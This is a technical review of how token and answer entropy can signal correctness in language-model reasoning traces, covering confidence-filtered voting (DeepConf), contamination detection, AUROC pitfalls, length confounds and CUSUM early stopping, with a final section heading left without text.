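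Refusals cause a different problem. A model trained to decline unanswerable questions may write "I don't know" with the same low entropy as a correct fact. As models learn to decline such questions more often, entropy becomes worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, even though the models are behaving better. This problem is easier to fix than that of confidently invented answers, because evaluators can usually recognize refusals from their text and set them aside before looking at entropy.

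Mason and Anand report that the signal reverses for citations. A model can fluently produce an author, a year and a plausible title because the format is regular. A real reference requires specific details that the model may struggle to recall, so it can have higher entropy than an invented one. An entropy filter would then flag the real reference first. Mason and Anand give no separate score for citations, and the 25 citation questions they list all concern fabricated references, so the size of the effect is unknown.

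The remedy is to look the reference up. Adding a lookup for citation questions raised accuracy from 90.2 to 91.8 percent when 30 percent of responses were checked. When only 10 percent were checked, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 81.7 to 81.1 percent.

### Memorised problems

A model can also write with near-zero entropy because it saw the problem and its solution during training. The answer is then often right, but the low entropy reflects recall and is weak evidence of how the model would do on a new problem. If somebody changed a number in a familiar problem, the model would probably repeat the memorised solution with low entropy, even where it no longer applies, because most of the text still matches the original.

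Ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning directly raise the probability of the training text, so unusually low perplexity is the traditional sign of memorisation, but it can't distinguish memorised text from text that is easy to predict. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses the CoDeC test, which measures how the model's confidence changes when other examples from the same dataset come first. These examples usually raise confidence on unseen data, but they disrupt recall and lower confidence on memorised data. The contamination score is the share of items on which confidence falls.

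Reinforcement learning makes contamination harder to detect, because it rewards correct answers without training the model to reproduce specific text. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a detector based on the model's internal activations could detect contamination from fine-tuning before GRPO training but not after it.

In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) added half of the AIME 2024 and 2025 problems to a reinforcement learning training set, then tried to identify which problems the model had seen. Existing detection methods, including perplexity, performed close to random guessing. Low entropy wasn't enough to identify the seen problems either, because after training most tokens were nearly deterministic on both seen and unseen problems.

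In Self-Critique, the method Tao and colleagues propose, the model first answers greedily, then receives its own answer with an instruction to solve the problem differently. The score is the cosine similarity between the two answers' token entropy sequences, multiplied by the ratio of the shorter length to the longer. On problems seen in training, the model tended to repeat its first approach, and the two sequences were more alike. Tao and colleagues report that Self-Critique improves AUROC by up to 30 percent over the earlier methods.

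Each AIME year has only 30 problems, so those comparisons use only about 15 seen and 15 unseen problems, though the study also used two sets of synthetic logic puzzles. Similarity can also be high for problems the model has not seen, because some problems have only one reasonable way to solve them.

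## Choosing among traces by their confidence

A model can be as confident in a wrong answer as in a right one, so low entropy doesn't prove that an answer is correct. It may still help a program choose among many traces for the same question. The usual method is majority voting, also called self-consistency, which returns the most common final answer. On AIME 2025, voting over 512 traces per question instead of using one raises Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 68 to 82 percent, but takes about 277 million tokens for the 30 questions.

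Those figures come from *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents DeepConf, a method that favors confident traces to make voting more accurate with less computation.

### Token confidence is not the opposite of entropy

DeepConf scores each position by its token confidence, which is minus the mean log-probability of the k most likely tokens:

C(t) = −(1/k) Σ ln p(v)

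When one token has nearly all the probability, the other k − 1 have very small probabilities, so their logarithms are large negative numbers and C is high. Token confidence averaged over a whole trace is a version of self-certainty, which Kang, Zhao and Song proposed in 2025 to measure how far the model's distribution is from uniform.

Entropy weights each log-probability by the token's own probability, while token confidence weights all k log-probabilities equally. Unlikely tokens therefore hardly affect entropy but largely determine confidence. The table compares the two measures for five invented distributions with k = 20.

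| Distribution | Entropy (nats) | Token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One token at 0.999999, 19 others share the rest | 0.00002 | 15.9 |
| One token at 0.999, 19 others share the rest | 0.011 | 9.4 |
| Two tokens at 0.6 and 0.399, 18 others share the rest | 0.68 | 8.9 |
| 20 equally likely tokens | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 100 equally likely tokens | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The settled positions in the top two rows have almost the same entropy, and the two-way fork in the third row is clearly different. Token confidence differs widely between the top two rows, and the fork's confidence is close to the second row's. Tokens with near-zero entropy make up half of an ordinary trace and add almost nothing to its mean entropy, but they can change its mean confidence considerably. The last row shows a flaw in using only the top 20 tokens, since confidence rises when the probability is spread over 100 tokens instead of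 20. Such flat distributions are probably rare in reasoning traces.

Mean confidence over the whole trace can hide a short breakdown, so Fu and colleagues compute group confidence, the mean over a sliding window of typically 2,048 tokens. Lowest-group confidence is the minimum over all windows, and bottom-10% confidence is the mean of the lowest tenth of windows. Tail confidence is the mean over the last 2,048 tokens, where the model reaches its answer.

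### Voting with the most confident traces

The study used five open-weight models on four mathematics competitions, and three of the models also answered GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model wrote 4,096 complete traces per problem. Fu and colleagues then drew 512 of these at random, took a vote on the answer, and repeated this 64 times. They also plotted the confidence of the 122,880 traces for the 30 problems of HMMT, a competition held by Harvard and MIT students. Tail and bottom-10% confidence separated correct traces from incorrect ones better than mean confidence did.

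One way to use the scores is to weight each trace's vote by its confidence, but this made almost no difference. Plain and weighted voting both averaged 83.0 percent over 23 combinations of model and benchmark. An example from *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows why. If four of five traces agree on a wrong answer and the fifth is right with twice their confidence, the wrong answer still wins by 4 to 2.

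Discarding traces before the vote has a larger effect. The table shows the percent accuracy of a weighted vote among only the most confident 10 percent of traces, about 51 of 512.

| Model and benchmark | Majority of 512 | Top 10% by mean | Top 10% by lowest group | Top 10% by tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 84.3 | 79.0 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 88.6 | 87.3 | 87.4 |
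| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6 | 74.0 | 77.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 85.3 | 93.2 | 90.1 | 89.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 99.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 80.3 | 92.0 | 88.9 |
| Average of all 23 | 83.0 | 83.9 | 84.4 | 84.5 |

The best-known result, 99.9 percent for gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, is a gain of one problem out of 30 over the plain vote. The same model lost almost four problems on HMMT when the filter used mean confidence. On those problems, the right answer usually won the vote among all traces but lost to a wrong one among the most confident tenth.

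Across the 20 combinations that involve competition mathematics, the strict filter based on lowest-group confidence raised the score in 12 and lowered it in 8. The changes ranged from −4.7 to +9.4 points and averaged +1.2. Keeping the top 90 percent of traces was safer but gained only 0.2 points on average. It is hard to predict which models will benefit. DeepSeek-8B is Qwen3-8B with further training on DeepSeek-R1's output, yet on AIME 2025 the filter raised DeepSeek-8B's score by about 5 points and lowered Qwen3-8B's by about as much. A user would need to test the filter on problems with known answers to find out whether it helps.

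### Stopping weak traces early

DeepConf can also apply the confidence test during generation. It first generates 16 complete traces for the question and records the lowest-group confidence of each. The strict version sets its threshold so that only the top 10 percent of these traces would pass, and the lenient version so that 90 percent would. DeepConf then stops any new trace as soon as the confidence of its current window falls below the threshold. Sampling ends when one answer has 95 percent of the weighted vote or when the total reaches 512 traces.

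The table compares the strict version with a majority vote over 512 complete traces.

| Model and benchmark | Tokens, majority (millions) | Tokens, strict DeepConf (millions) | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, strict DeepConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 | 323 | 49 | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 355 | 78 | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 200 | 66 | 84.8% | 89.5% |
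| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 277 | 131 | 82.5% | 78.1% |

On the competition problems, the strict version saved 44 to 85 percent of the tokens, and the lenient version saved 17 to 59 percent.

Much of this saving comes from ending sampling once the answers agree, which doesn't require token probabilities. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, stopping weak traces reduced token use from 200 to 140 million, and the agreement rule reduced it to 66 million. In the lenient version, stopping weak traces saved only about 6 million tokens, while the agreement rule saved more than 100 million. The strict threshold should stop about nine traces in ten, so a saving of only 30 percent means that the stopped traces were, on average, already about two-thirds complete.

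A simpler way to save tokens is to sample fewer traces. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) compared this with stopping traces early based on confidence, using the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output and 16 traces for each of 200 MATH-500 and 300 GSM8K problems. With half the tokens of the full set, sampling fewer traces scored 90.0 percent on MATH-500, while the best early-stopping rule scored 88.4 percent. On GSM8K the methods were within 0.6 points of each other. Confidence-based stopping therefore showed no advantage here, although the MATH-500 gap is only about three problems and the model is much smaller than most in the DeepConf study.

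### What an AUROC of 0.746 means

In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each MATH-500 question 20 times and computed full-vocabulary entropies for the 9,951 non-empty responses.

| Summary of a response | Mean, correct (nats) | Mean, incorrect (nats) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.177 | 0.371 | 0.746 |
| Largest rise between neighboring tokens | 1.912 | 2.655 | 0.724 |
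| Peak token entropy | 3.147 | 3.787 | 0.677 |

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw the curve, one flags every response whose mean entropy exceeds a threshold and plots the share of wrong responses flagged against the share of right responses flagged, repeating this for lower and lower thresholds. An area of 0.746 means that in about three out of four pairs of one wrong and one right response, the wrong one has the higher mean entropy.

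A user deciding whether to trust a single response must compare its entropy with a threshold rather than with another response's entropy. As a simplification, suppose the entropies of right and wrong responses follow two normal distributions with equal spread. With an AUROC of 0.746, a threshold halfway between the two means flags 68 percent of the wrong responses and 32 percent of the right ones. A threshold that flags only 5 percent of the right responses catches just 24 percent of the wrong ones.

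How reliably a flag indicates a wrong answer also depends on how often the model is right. If it answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, the halfway threshold flags 136 wrong answers and 256 right ones, so about two-thirds of the flags are false alarms. Of the 608 answers that pass, 64 are wrong. Setting aside the flagged answers, 39 percent of the total, therefore reduces the error rate from 20 percent to about 11 percent among those that remain.

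Entropy may be more useful for choosing where to start rewriting a response than for rejecting an answer. REWIND finds the highest-entropy token in a response, looks back up to five tokens for the largest rise in entropy, and moves to the nearest preceding punctuation mark or similar boundary. It then rewrites everything after that point and uses the probabilities of the old and new text to decide which to keep.

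Ding and colleagues added an extra rewrite from a chosen point to a sampler that already rewrites responses from random points. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.6 to 77.6 percent. An extra rewrite from a random boundary gave only 73.2 percent, so most of the gain came from choosing where to rewrite. Rewriting from the entropy peak gave 74.2 percent, while rewriting from a random point in the window before it gave 75.2 percent. A peak may often result from a bad choice a few words earlier.

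In 7.6 percent of all problems, the final answer was wrong but the response had no clear entropy spike. These confident errors make up about a third of REWIND's remaining failures. In the other two-thirds, the method found a spike, but rewriting did not produce the right answer.

### Hard problems or wrong answers

The AUROC of 0.746 comes from ranking all 9,951 responses together, so nearly every pair of right and wrong responses it compares comes from two different problems. If hard problems raise the entropy of all responses, right or wrong, entropy will appear to detect errors even if it only tracks problem difficulty.

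Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a model that answers two questions ten times each. It gets the first right nine times, and all ten responses have a confidence of 1. It gets the second right once, and all ten have a confidence of 0. The AUROC over all 20 responses is 0.9, even though confidence can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones within either question.

Entropy tends to be higher on harder problems. In *EAGER*, Scalena, Zotos and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-4B write 32 responses to each problem in five benchmarks and averaged the highest 0.1 percent of token entropies in each response. The correlation between this peak entropy and the share of correct responses was about −0.55.

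Problem difficulty alone can also produce a high AUROC. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) scored each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 responses by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded, usually just one other attempt. This score doesn't use the response itself, yet its AUROC was 0.873, and it reached 0.917 for a Llama model on GPQA-Diamond with 256 attempts per question. A pooled AUROC of 0.75 or 0.85 is therefore not enough to show that a measure can be used to identify wrong traces.

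A fair test compares right and wrong responses to the same question. Ding and colleagues made this comparison on the 463 MATH-500 questions that had both. For each question, they averaged the entropy over all tokens in the right responses and over all tokens in the wrong ones. The average for wrong responses was higher on 88 percent of the questions, and the median increase was 84 percent. Question difficulty therefore does not fully explain the link between entropy and errors in this model.

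The 88 percent refers to averages over several responses, which are less noisy than single responses. If each average covered ten responses, entropies were normally distributed, and the separation were the same for every question, 88 percent would correspond to an AUROC of only about 0.65 for pairs of single responses. If one average covered two responses and the other 18, the AUROC would be about 0.73.

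*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on four benchmarks, with 30 responses per question. One of its confidence measures, the length-normalized probability of a response, is 1 divided by the response's perplexity. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the right answer had the lower perplexity 59.0 percent of the time. When asked whether each answer was correct, the models gave "yes" a higher probability for the right answer 62.3 percent of the time.

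Zhou and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They tested four confidence measures with five reasoning models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. For each measure, they computed the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers to the same question. They also computed the probability that, of two questions, the one the model answers correctly more often has the higher average confidence. One of the measures, the logit gap, is the difference between the logits of the most likely token and the twentieth most likely. All four measures use the top 20 tokens or fewer.

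| Measure, averaged over the trace | Right or wrong, same question | Easier or harder question |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.615 | 0.740 |
| Self-certainty | 0.615 | 0.733 |
| Entropy | 0.532 | 0.664 |
| Log-probability of the top token | 0.528 | 0.659 |

Every measure was better at ranking questions than at ranking answers to the same question. The logit gap had an AUROC of 0.80 when all responses were pooled, because 99 percent of the pairs came from different questions. Its AUROC was 0.58 when only answers to the same question were compared, with all pairs weighted equally.

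Within questions, entropy was close to chance for four of the five models, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.51, but reached 0.67 for Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model. For the two Qwen3 models, self-certainty reached 0.67 and 0.64, while entropy was at 0.50. This fits the formulas, since self-certainty and the logit gap both depend on how improbable the unlikely tokens are, even at settled positions, which has little effect on entropy.

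The two columns differ partly because they cover different questions. Questions that a model always or never answers correctly can't contribute to the same-question column, but they are the easiest to rank by difficulty. When Zhou and colleagues removed them from both columns, the logit gap's score for ranking questions fell from 0.740 to 0.666. The difference between the columns was then no longer statistically clear for the logit gap or self-certainty, but it was still clear for the other two measures.

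The results also depend on the model and benchmark. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) compares the confidence of right and wrong traces for three pairings of model and benchmark. It finds clear separation in one, almost complete overlap in another, and higher confidence for wrong traces in the third. Entropy's better result in REWIND comes from a mathematics model without long reasoning traces.

Token-level measures may not be the best source of confidence. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports that the confidence models stated in words had an average AUROC of 0.74 across nine benchmarks and four models, with difficulty held constant. In Mason and Anand's small models, however, stated confidence was worse than chance on factual questions.

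### Why a weak signal adds little to a vote

Another of REWIND's measurements helps explain the mixed results of filtering. Ding and colleagues grouped questions by how many of the 20 responses were right. Wrong responses had the highest entropy on questions the model usually answered correctly, and lower entropy on questions it usually got wrong. High entropy therefore mainly identifies errors that a majority vote would reject anyway. Wrong traces look comparatively confident on the hardest questions, where most traces agree on a wrong answer.

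Even if confidence is only slightly higher for right answers than for wrong answers to the same question, it can still reduce the number of samples a vote needs when the correct answer is already the most common. Taubenfeld and colleagues give the example of a model that chooses between two answers and is right 60 percent of the time. A majority vote needs 40 samples to reach 90 percent accuracy, but fewer than ten are enough if right answers get twice the weight of wrong ones. In their experiments, a vote weighted by response probability needed 10 samples to match a plain vote with about 14.6. They increased the differences in confidence before voting, using a setting tuned on held-out questions, and the reduction in samples was smaller without this step.

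Zhou and colleagues use confidence for both purposes but measure it in different parts of the trace, because signs of a problem's difficulty appear early, while signs of a correct answer appear mostly near the end. Their program keeps sampling until 32 traces have high confidence in their first 1,000 tokens or it has sampled 256 in total. It then weights each trace's vote by the trace's confidence rank over its last 500 tokens.

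Compared with a majority vote over 256 traces, the method used 82 percent fewer tokens and raised average accuracy from 78.7 to 79.5 percent. The sampling rule alone lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, and the weighted vote added 1.1 points. A fixed budget of about 45 traces per question would use roughly the same number of tokens, and majority votes usually change slowly as traces are added at that size, so the confidence measure shouldn't get credit for the whole saving.

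DeepConf also reports better results from using confidence at the end of the trace. Filtering by confidence in the last tenth of each trace raised average accuracy from 83.0 to 84.6 percent, while filtering by the first tenth lowered it to 81.9.

### Length within the same problem

Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty but not for length, since wrong traces for a question are often longer than right ones. Mallappa measured how much of DeepConf's lowest-group score comes from length, using only questions with both right and wrong answers and excluding traces that hit the token limit.

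| Ranking within a problem | AUROC, MATH-500 | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest trace first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest-group confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest-group confidence, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

After Mallappa subtracted the part of the score that trace length predicts, the rest was no better than chance. One reason is that the score is the lowest value among a trace's windows. A longer trace has more windows, so its lowest value tends to be lower even if the reasoning is no worse.

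If tokens varied independently, averaging over 2,048 of them would nearly eliminate this effect, but confidence drifts slowly over hundreds of tokens. Mallappa showed this drift within single MATH-500 traces. The lowest-group confidence was 0.74 lower over the first 6,144 tokens than over the first 2,048. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens' confidence values, which removes the drift but keeps the values, the difference was only 0.15.

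A program could have ranked these traces at least as well by counting tokens. Confidence may still be useful, because a model that struggles with a problem may write more and be less confident for the same reason, and in that case subtracting length also removes real information. The evidence comes from one small model, with only 31 suitable problems from MATH-500 and 96 from GSM8K. Three-quarters of the GSM8K traces that gave an answer were shorter than one window, so their score is simply the mean. DeepConf's largest gains came from bigger models on harder problems, where the relation between length and correctness may be different.

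### Estimating accuracy for a whole set of problems

The link between entropy and difficulty complicates choosing among traces, but it helps in estimating a model's accuracy on a whole set of problems. Entropy Sentinel, the system for which Memoli Buffa and Del Corro compared entropy summaries, is mainly designed to make such estimates. It trains a small classifier on graded answers to use a response's entropy profile to predict the probability that the response is correct. For a new set of problems without known answers, it averages these probabilities to estimate the model's accuracy.

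Estimating a model's overall accuracy is easier than judging a single response, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and the classifier gives every response a 70 percent chance of being correct. The average probability matches the model's accuracy exactly, but the classifier can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones because it gives them all the same probability, so its AUROC is 0.5.

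Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained the classifier on an easy benchmark, GSM8K, and a hard one, OlympiadBench, then used it to estimate accuracy on eight others. The average error was 3 percentage points for Phi-3.5-mini and between 7 and 15 points for the other eight models. The size of these errors was almost unrelated to how well the classifier separated right from wrong responses (R² of 0.005).

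For eight of the nine models, the correlation between estimated and true accuracy was at least 0.90. A high correlation is easier to achieve here because the benchmarks vary widely in difficulty, from school arithmetic to LiveMathBench, where the models averaged about 11 percent. With an error of 13 points, the estimates are accurate enough to separate these benchmarks but not to detect a slight decline in a model's accuracy.

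Averaging can't remove an error that all the responses share. If the model is confidently wrong about a new kind of problem, the classifier will overrate nearly every response. The choice of training problems therefore matters a great deal. Training on only one benchmark gave a median error of 20 to 27 points, depending on the model. Training on two benchmarks of medium difficulty, MATH and SciBench, gave average errors of 9 to 19 points. This was worse than training on the easy and hard pair, which included both typical successes and typical failures.

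A simpler method often did better than the classifier. It sets a threshold on one number, such as the maximum entropy in a response, and counts the responses on the correct side. Over all choices of training benchmarks, its median error with maximum entropy was 8 points, compared with 13 for the classifier.

The method was less reliable for the chat conversations scored by an AI judge. For four of the nine models, the estimates had correlations of 0.79 to 0.91 with the judge's average scores across 11 categories. For the other five, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.54, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. How well the method worked for a model on mathematics didn't predict how well it would work on chat, so anyone monitoring a model this way would first need to check the estimates against graded conversations from that model.

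## How entropy changes over the course of a trace

Several studies track uncertainty step by step instead of averaging it over a whole trace, and some argue that how uncertainty changes predicts correctness better than how high it is.

Some of these studies measure the token entropy of the trace itself. Others measure answer entropy, but instead of sampling whole traces, they interrupt one trace and have the model finish it several times from that point. The two measures can differ. Token entropy may be high because the next sentence could be phrased in many ways, even if nearly every completion reaches the same answer. It may also be near zero during a long sum while the final answer still varies between completions.

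### Answer entropy after each step

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, tracked answer entropy through solutions to 300 GSM8K problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write long reasoning traces, produced one solution per problem at temperature 0.1. Zhao split each solution into steps, about five on average, and had the model complete the solution five times from the end of each step at temperature 0.7. The entropy of the five answers is 0 if they all agree, 0.50 nats if four agree, and 1.61 nats if all five differ.

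Zhao calls a trace monotone if its answer entropy never rises by more than 0.01 nats between steps, so a trace that stays at zero counts as monotone. Of the 221 monotone traces, 68.8 percent were right, compared with 46.8 percent of the other 79. The total fall in entropy from first to last step had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.06).

Zhao concludes that the shape of the entropy curve matters but the size of the fall does not. Easy problems may explain why the size doesn't matter. If the model strongly favors one answer from the start, its entropy is already low and can't fall much, yet the answer is usually right.

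Whether a trace passes the monotone test also depends on the model's level of uncertainty, even when that level stays constant. Suppose a trace has five measurements, each based on only five completions, and the model has a 99 percent chance of giving its leading answer in each completion. About 82 percent of such traces would pass the test. If the chance were 95 percent, only about 39 percent would pass. Longer traces also have more chances to fail.

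Zhao repeated the measurement but sampled the five completions at other temperatures. The accuracy gap between monotone and other traces was 23.1 points at temperature 0.3, 16.6 at 0.5, 21.9 at 0.7 and 14.4 at 1. The gap shows no steady trend, and all four values fall within the main result's 95 percent interval of 9.5 to 34.3 points.

Three more runs with different random seeds gave gaps of only 5.2, 8.3 and 13.8 points. On the full GSM8K test set of 1,319 problems, the gap was 11.5 points, and overall accuracy was about 89 percent, compared with 63 percent in the first run. A random sample of 300 problems would almost never differ that much from the full set by chance, so something besides the sample probably changed. The gap on MATH-500 was larger, at 33.3 points.

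Difficulty doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. Zhao grouped the 300 problems by how well three independent solutions agreed, and monotone traces were 18 to 24 points more accurate within every group. But filtering by agreement took fewer tokens than the monotone test. When Zhao kept the 73.7 percent of problems on which the three solutions agreed best, the majority answer was right 70.6 percent of the time, using about 830 tokens per problem. The monotone test kept the same share at 68.8 percent accuracy and used about 1,500 tokens per problem.

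### The preregistered reproduction

*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026) repeated the study on all of GSM8K and MATH-500 with four models. Cochran registered the hypotheses, success criteria and exclusion rule on August 29, 2026, before the confirmatory runs. The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model Zhao used.

| Registered claim | Criterion | Result (GSM8K, MATH-500) |
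|---|---|---|
| Monotone traces are more accurate | Interval for the gap above zero | Held: +9.6 and +27.5 points |
| The total fall predicts almost nothing | Correlation between −0.10 and 0.10 | Held on GSM8K (−0.02), failed on MATH-500 (+0.41) |
| Accuracy drops as the number of rises grows | Correlation below zero | Held: −0.17 and −0.34 |
| A filter using the number of rises and the final agreement accepts fewer wrong answers than the monotone test | Interval for the reduction above zero | Held: 1.4 and 15.5 points |

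The last result needed a correction because the original analysis let the filter accept more traces than the monotone test did. A fifth hypothesis concerned a reasoning model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output. It had no threshold for success, and its purpose was only to measure the size of the gap.

The next table covers all four models. Its last two columns show how well the number of rises and the answer entropy at the last step each separate right from wrong answers, measured by AUROC.

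| Model and benchmark | Accuracy gap (points) | Correlation of total fall | AUROC, number of rises | AUROC, final answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | +9.6 | −0.02 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | +27.5 | +0.41 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | +20.7 | +0.03 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH-500 | +7.5 | +0.16 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | +21.9 | +0.13 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
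| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | +21.9 | +0.37 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | +48.9 | +0.46 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | +10.0 | +0.38 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The total fall in entropy did not predict correctness in the one setting where Zhao had measured it, but it did in most others. Since the total fall is the first entropy minus the last, it will also predict correctness wherever the last entropy does so strongly. The final answer entropy predicted correctness better than the number of rises did in seven of the eight rows, so in these runs the uncertainty at the end was usually a better guide than how it changed along the way.

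Part of that advantage comes from how Cochran scored the answers. Cochran marked the majority answer from the last five completions as right or wrong, and calculated the final entropy from the same five. Cochran also scored the answer in the trace itself on 100 MATH-500 problems. The AUROC of the final entropy fell from 0.77 to 0.70, while the AUROC of the number of rises stayed at 0.66.

Zhao also found that among traces with at least one rise in entropy, the size of the largest rise didn't matter. This held up, as the correlation between that size and correctness was between −0.14 and +0.03 in every row. The shortcut of using only the first two changes in entropy held up less well. It gave 76 percent of the full accuracy gap in Zhao's data, but for the same model Cochran got 50 percent on GSM8K and 22 percent on MATH-500.

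Truncated traces probably don't explain the positive correlation between the total fall in entropy and correctness on MATH-500. Cochran limited traces to 600 tokens, which cut off 36 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's. A trace cut off before it settles on an answer has had little fall in entropy and is more likely to be wrong, so truncation alone could create a positive correlation. But when Cochran raised the limit to 1,280 tokens, only 3.2 percent of traces were cut off and the correlation grew stronger, with a 95 percent interval of 0.42 to 0.57.

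The other possible explanation was temperature. Zhao generated the traces at 0.1, while Cochran's program used 0.7 for both traces and completions. Cochran compared the two temperatures at Zhao's limit of 512 tokens. At 0.1, 44.8 percent of traces were truncated and the median length was 476 tokens; at 0.7, the figures were 45.0 percent and 471 tokens. Temperature therefore didn't act through length or truncation. It could still affect how far a trace of a given length has settled on an answer, but testing that would require repeating the whole measurement at 0.1.

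A larger limitation is that this version of the monotone test, which was designed for solutions of a few hundred tokens, doesn't work on long reasoning traces. Only 17 of the reasoning model's 1,319 GSM8K traces and 3 of its 500 MATH-500 traces were monotone, so its accuracy gaps mean very little. Its GSM8K accuracy was 34 percent, mainly because many traces ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. Even with a limit of 4,096 tokens, 22 percent of its traces on a sample of 50 MATH-500 problems were unfinished.

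Cochran also skipped some planned checks, including repeated seeds and other ways of splitting steps. The splitting matters because the models were told to put each step on its own line, but the program split traces at blank lines. As a result, Cochran had to exclude 14 percent of Mistral's GSM8K traces, most of which the program had treated as a single step.

### An uncertain stretch and a sharp drop

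Xu, He and colleagues (2026) studied long traces from three reasoning models in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Every 128 tokens, they inserted a phrase such as "The answer is", let the model write an answer, and averaged the token entropy over that answer. This average comes from a single elicited answer, so it differs from both the token entropy of the trace and answer entropy in the sense used so far.

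They describe two phases. In the uncertain phase, entropy is high, the answers vary, and fewer than 20 percent are right. Entropy then drops sharply, and in the confident phase that follows, more than 60 percent are right. The confident phase began 30 to 34 percent of the way through the trace on easy problems and 52 to 56 percent on hard ones. Traces that reached it earlier were more often right, with correlations between its starting point and correctness of −0.26 to −0.45.

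The drop in Xu and colleagues' averaged curve is sharp partly because of how they aligned the traces. They lined them up at the point where each one's entropy fell most steeply, and any set of noisy curves lined up that way will show a sudden fall there. The lasting difference between entropy levels before and after the drop is better evidence for two phases. For the 7-billion-parameter R1 model on AIME 2025, only 36 percent of traces made one clean transition, while 63 percent went back and forth at least once and 1 percent never became confident.

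### The CUSUM stopping rule

If a trace can look confident and then become uncertain again, a program shouldn't stop at the first low reading. Xu and colleagues use CUSUM (cumulative sum), a method from the 1950s for detecting a change in a sequence of measurements. They first use 100 traces to estimate how often each entropy value occurs in the uncertain region, f0, and in the confident region, f1. The program then works as follows:

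1. At probe i, it measures the entropy H(i) of an elicited answer.
2. It computes the evidence Z(i) = ln( f1(H(i)) / f0(H(i)) ), which is positive if the value is more typical of the confident region.
3. It updates a running total, S(i) = max(0, S(i − 1) + Z(i)), which starts at 0 and can't go below it.
4. When S(i) reaches a threshold h, it stops the trace and returns the latest answer.

In a small example, entropy readings are grouped as low, middle or high. In the confident region, 80 percent of readings are low, 15 percent are middle and 5 percent are high. In the uncertain region, the shares are 20, 30 and 50 percent. The evidence is then ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 for a low reading, −0.69 for a middle one and −2.30 for a high one. The example uses h = 4.

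| Probe | Reading | Evidence | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | −2.30 | 0 |
| 2 | Low | +1.39 | 1.39 |
| 3 | Middle | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4 | High | −2.30 | 0 |
| 5 | Low | +1.39 | 1.39 |
| 6 | Low | +1.39 | 2.77 |
| 7 | Low | +1.39 | 4.16 |

The rule stops at probe 7, after 896 tokens. A rule that accepted the first low reading would have stopped at probe 2, before the model became uncertain again.

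Xu and colleagues chose much higher thresholds because answers keep improving for a while after the entropy drops. The table compares full traces with traces stopped early, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond.

| Model | Threshold h | Accuracy, full trace | Accuracy, stopped early | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 35 | 45.0% | 44.4% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 125 | 74.3% | 73.3% | 5.6% |
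| Qwen3-14B | 65 | 73.7% | 71.5% | 11.1% |

The paper reports an overall token reduction of 11.1 percent, but its average token counts, about 13,800 for full traces and 12,413 with early stopping, give 10.1 percent. Average accuracy fell by 1.3 points.

The savings are modest because the thresholds are high. In the confident region, each probe of Qwen3-4B adds 1.31 to the total on average, so reaching 125 takes about 95 probes, or 12,000 tokens. The model's average trace on GPQA-Diamond has only 9,442 tokens. The rule therefore mostly shortens traces that continue long after the answer has settled.

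Waiting longer to stop protects accuracy on traces that go back and forth. On the R1 model's AIME 2025 traces of this kind, CUSUM lowered accuracy from 55.6 to 54.1 percent, while DEER, which stops at the first sufficiently confident answer, lowered it to 41.0 percent.

### Entropy after an end-of-thinking marker

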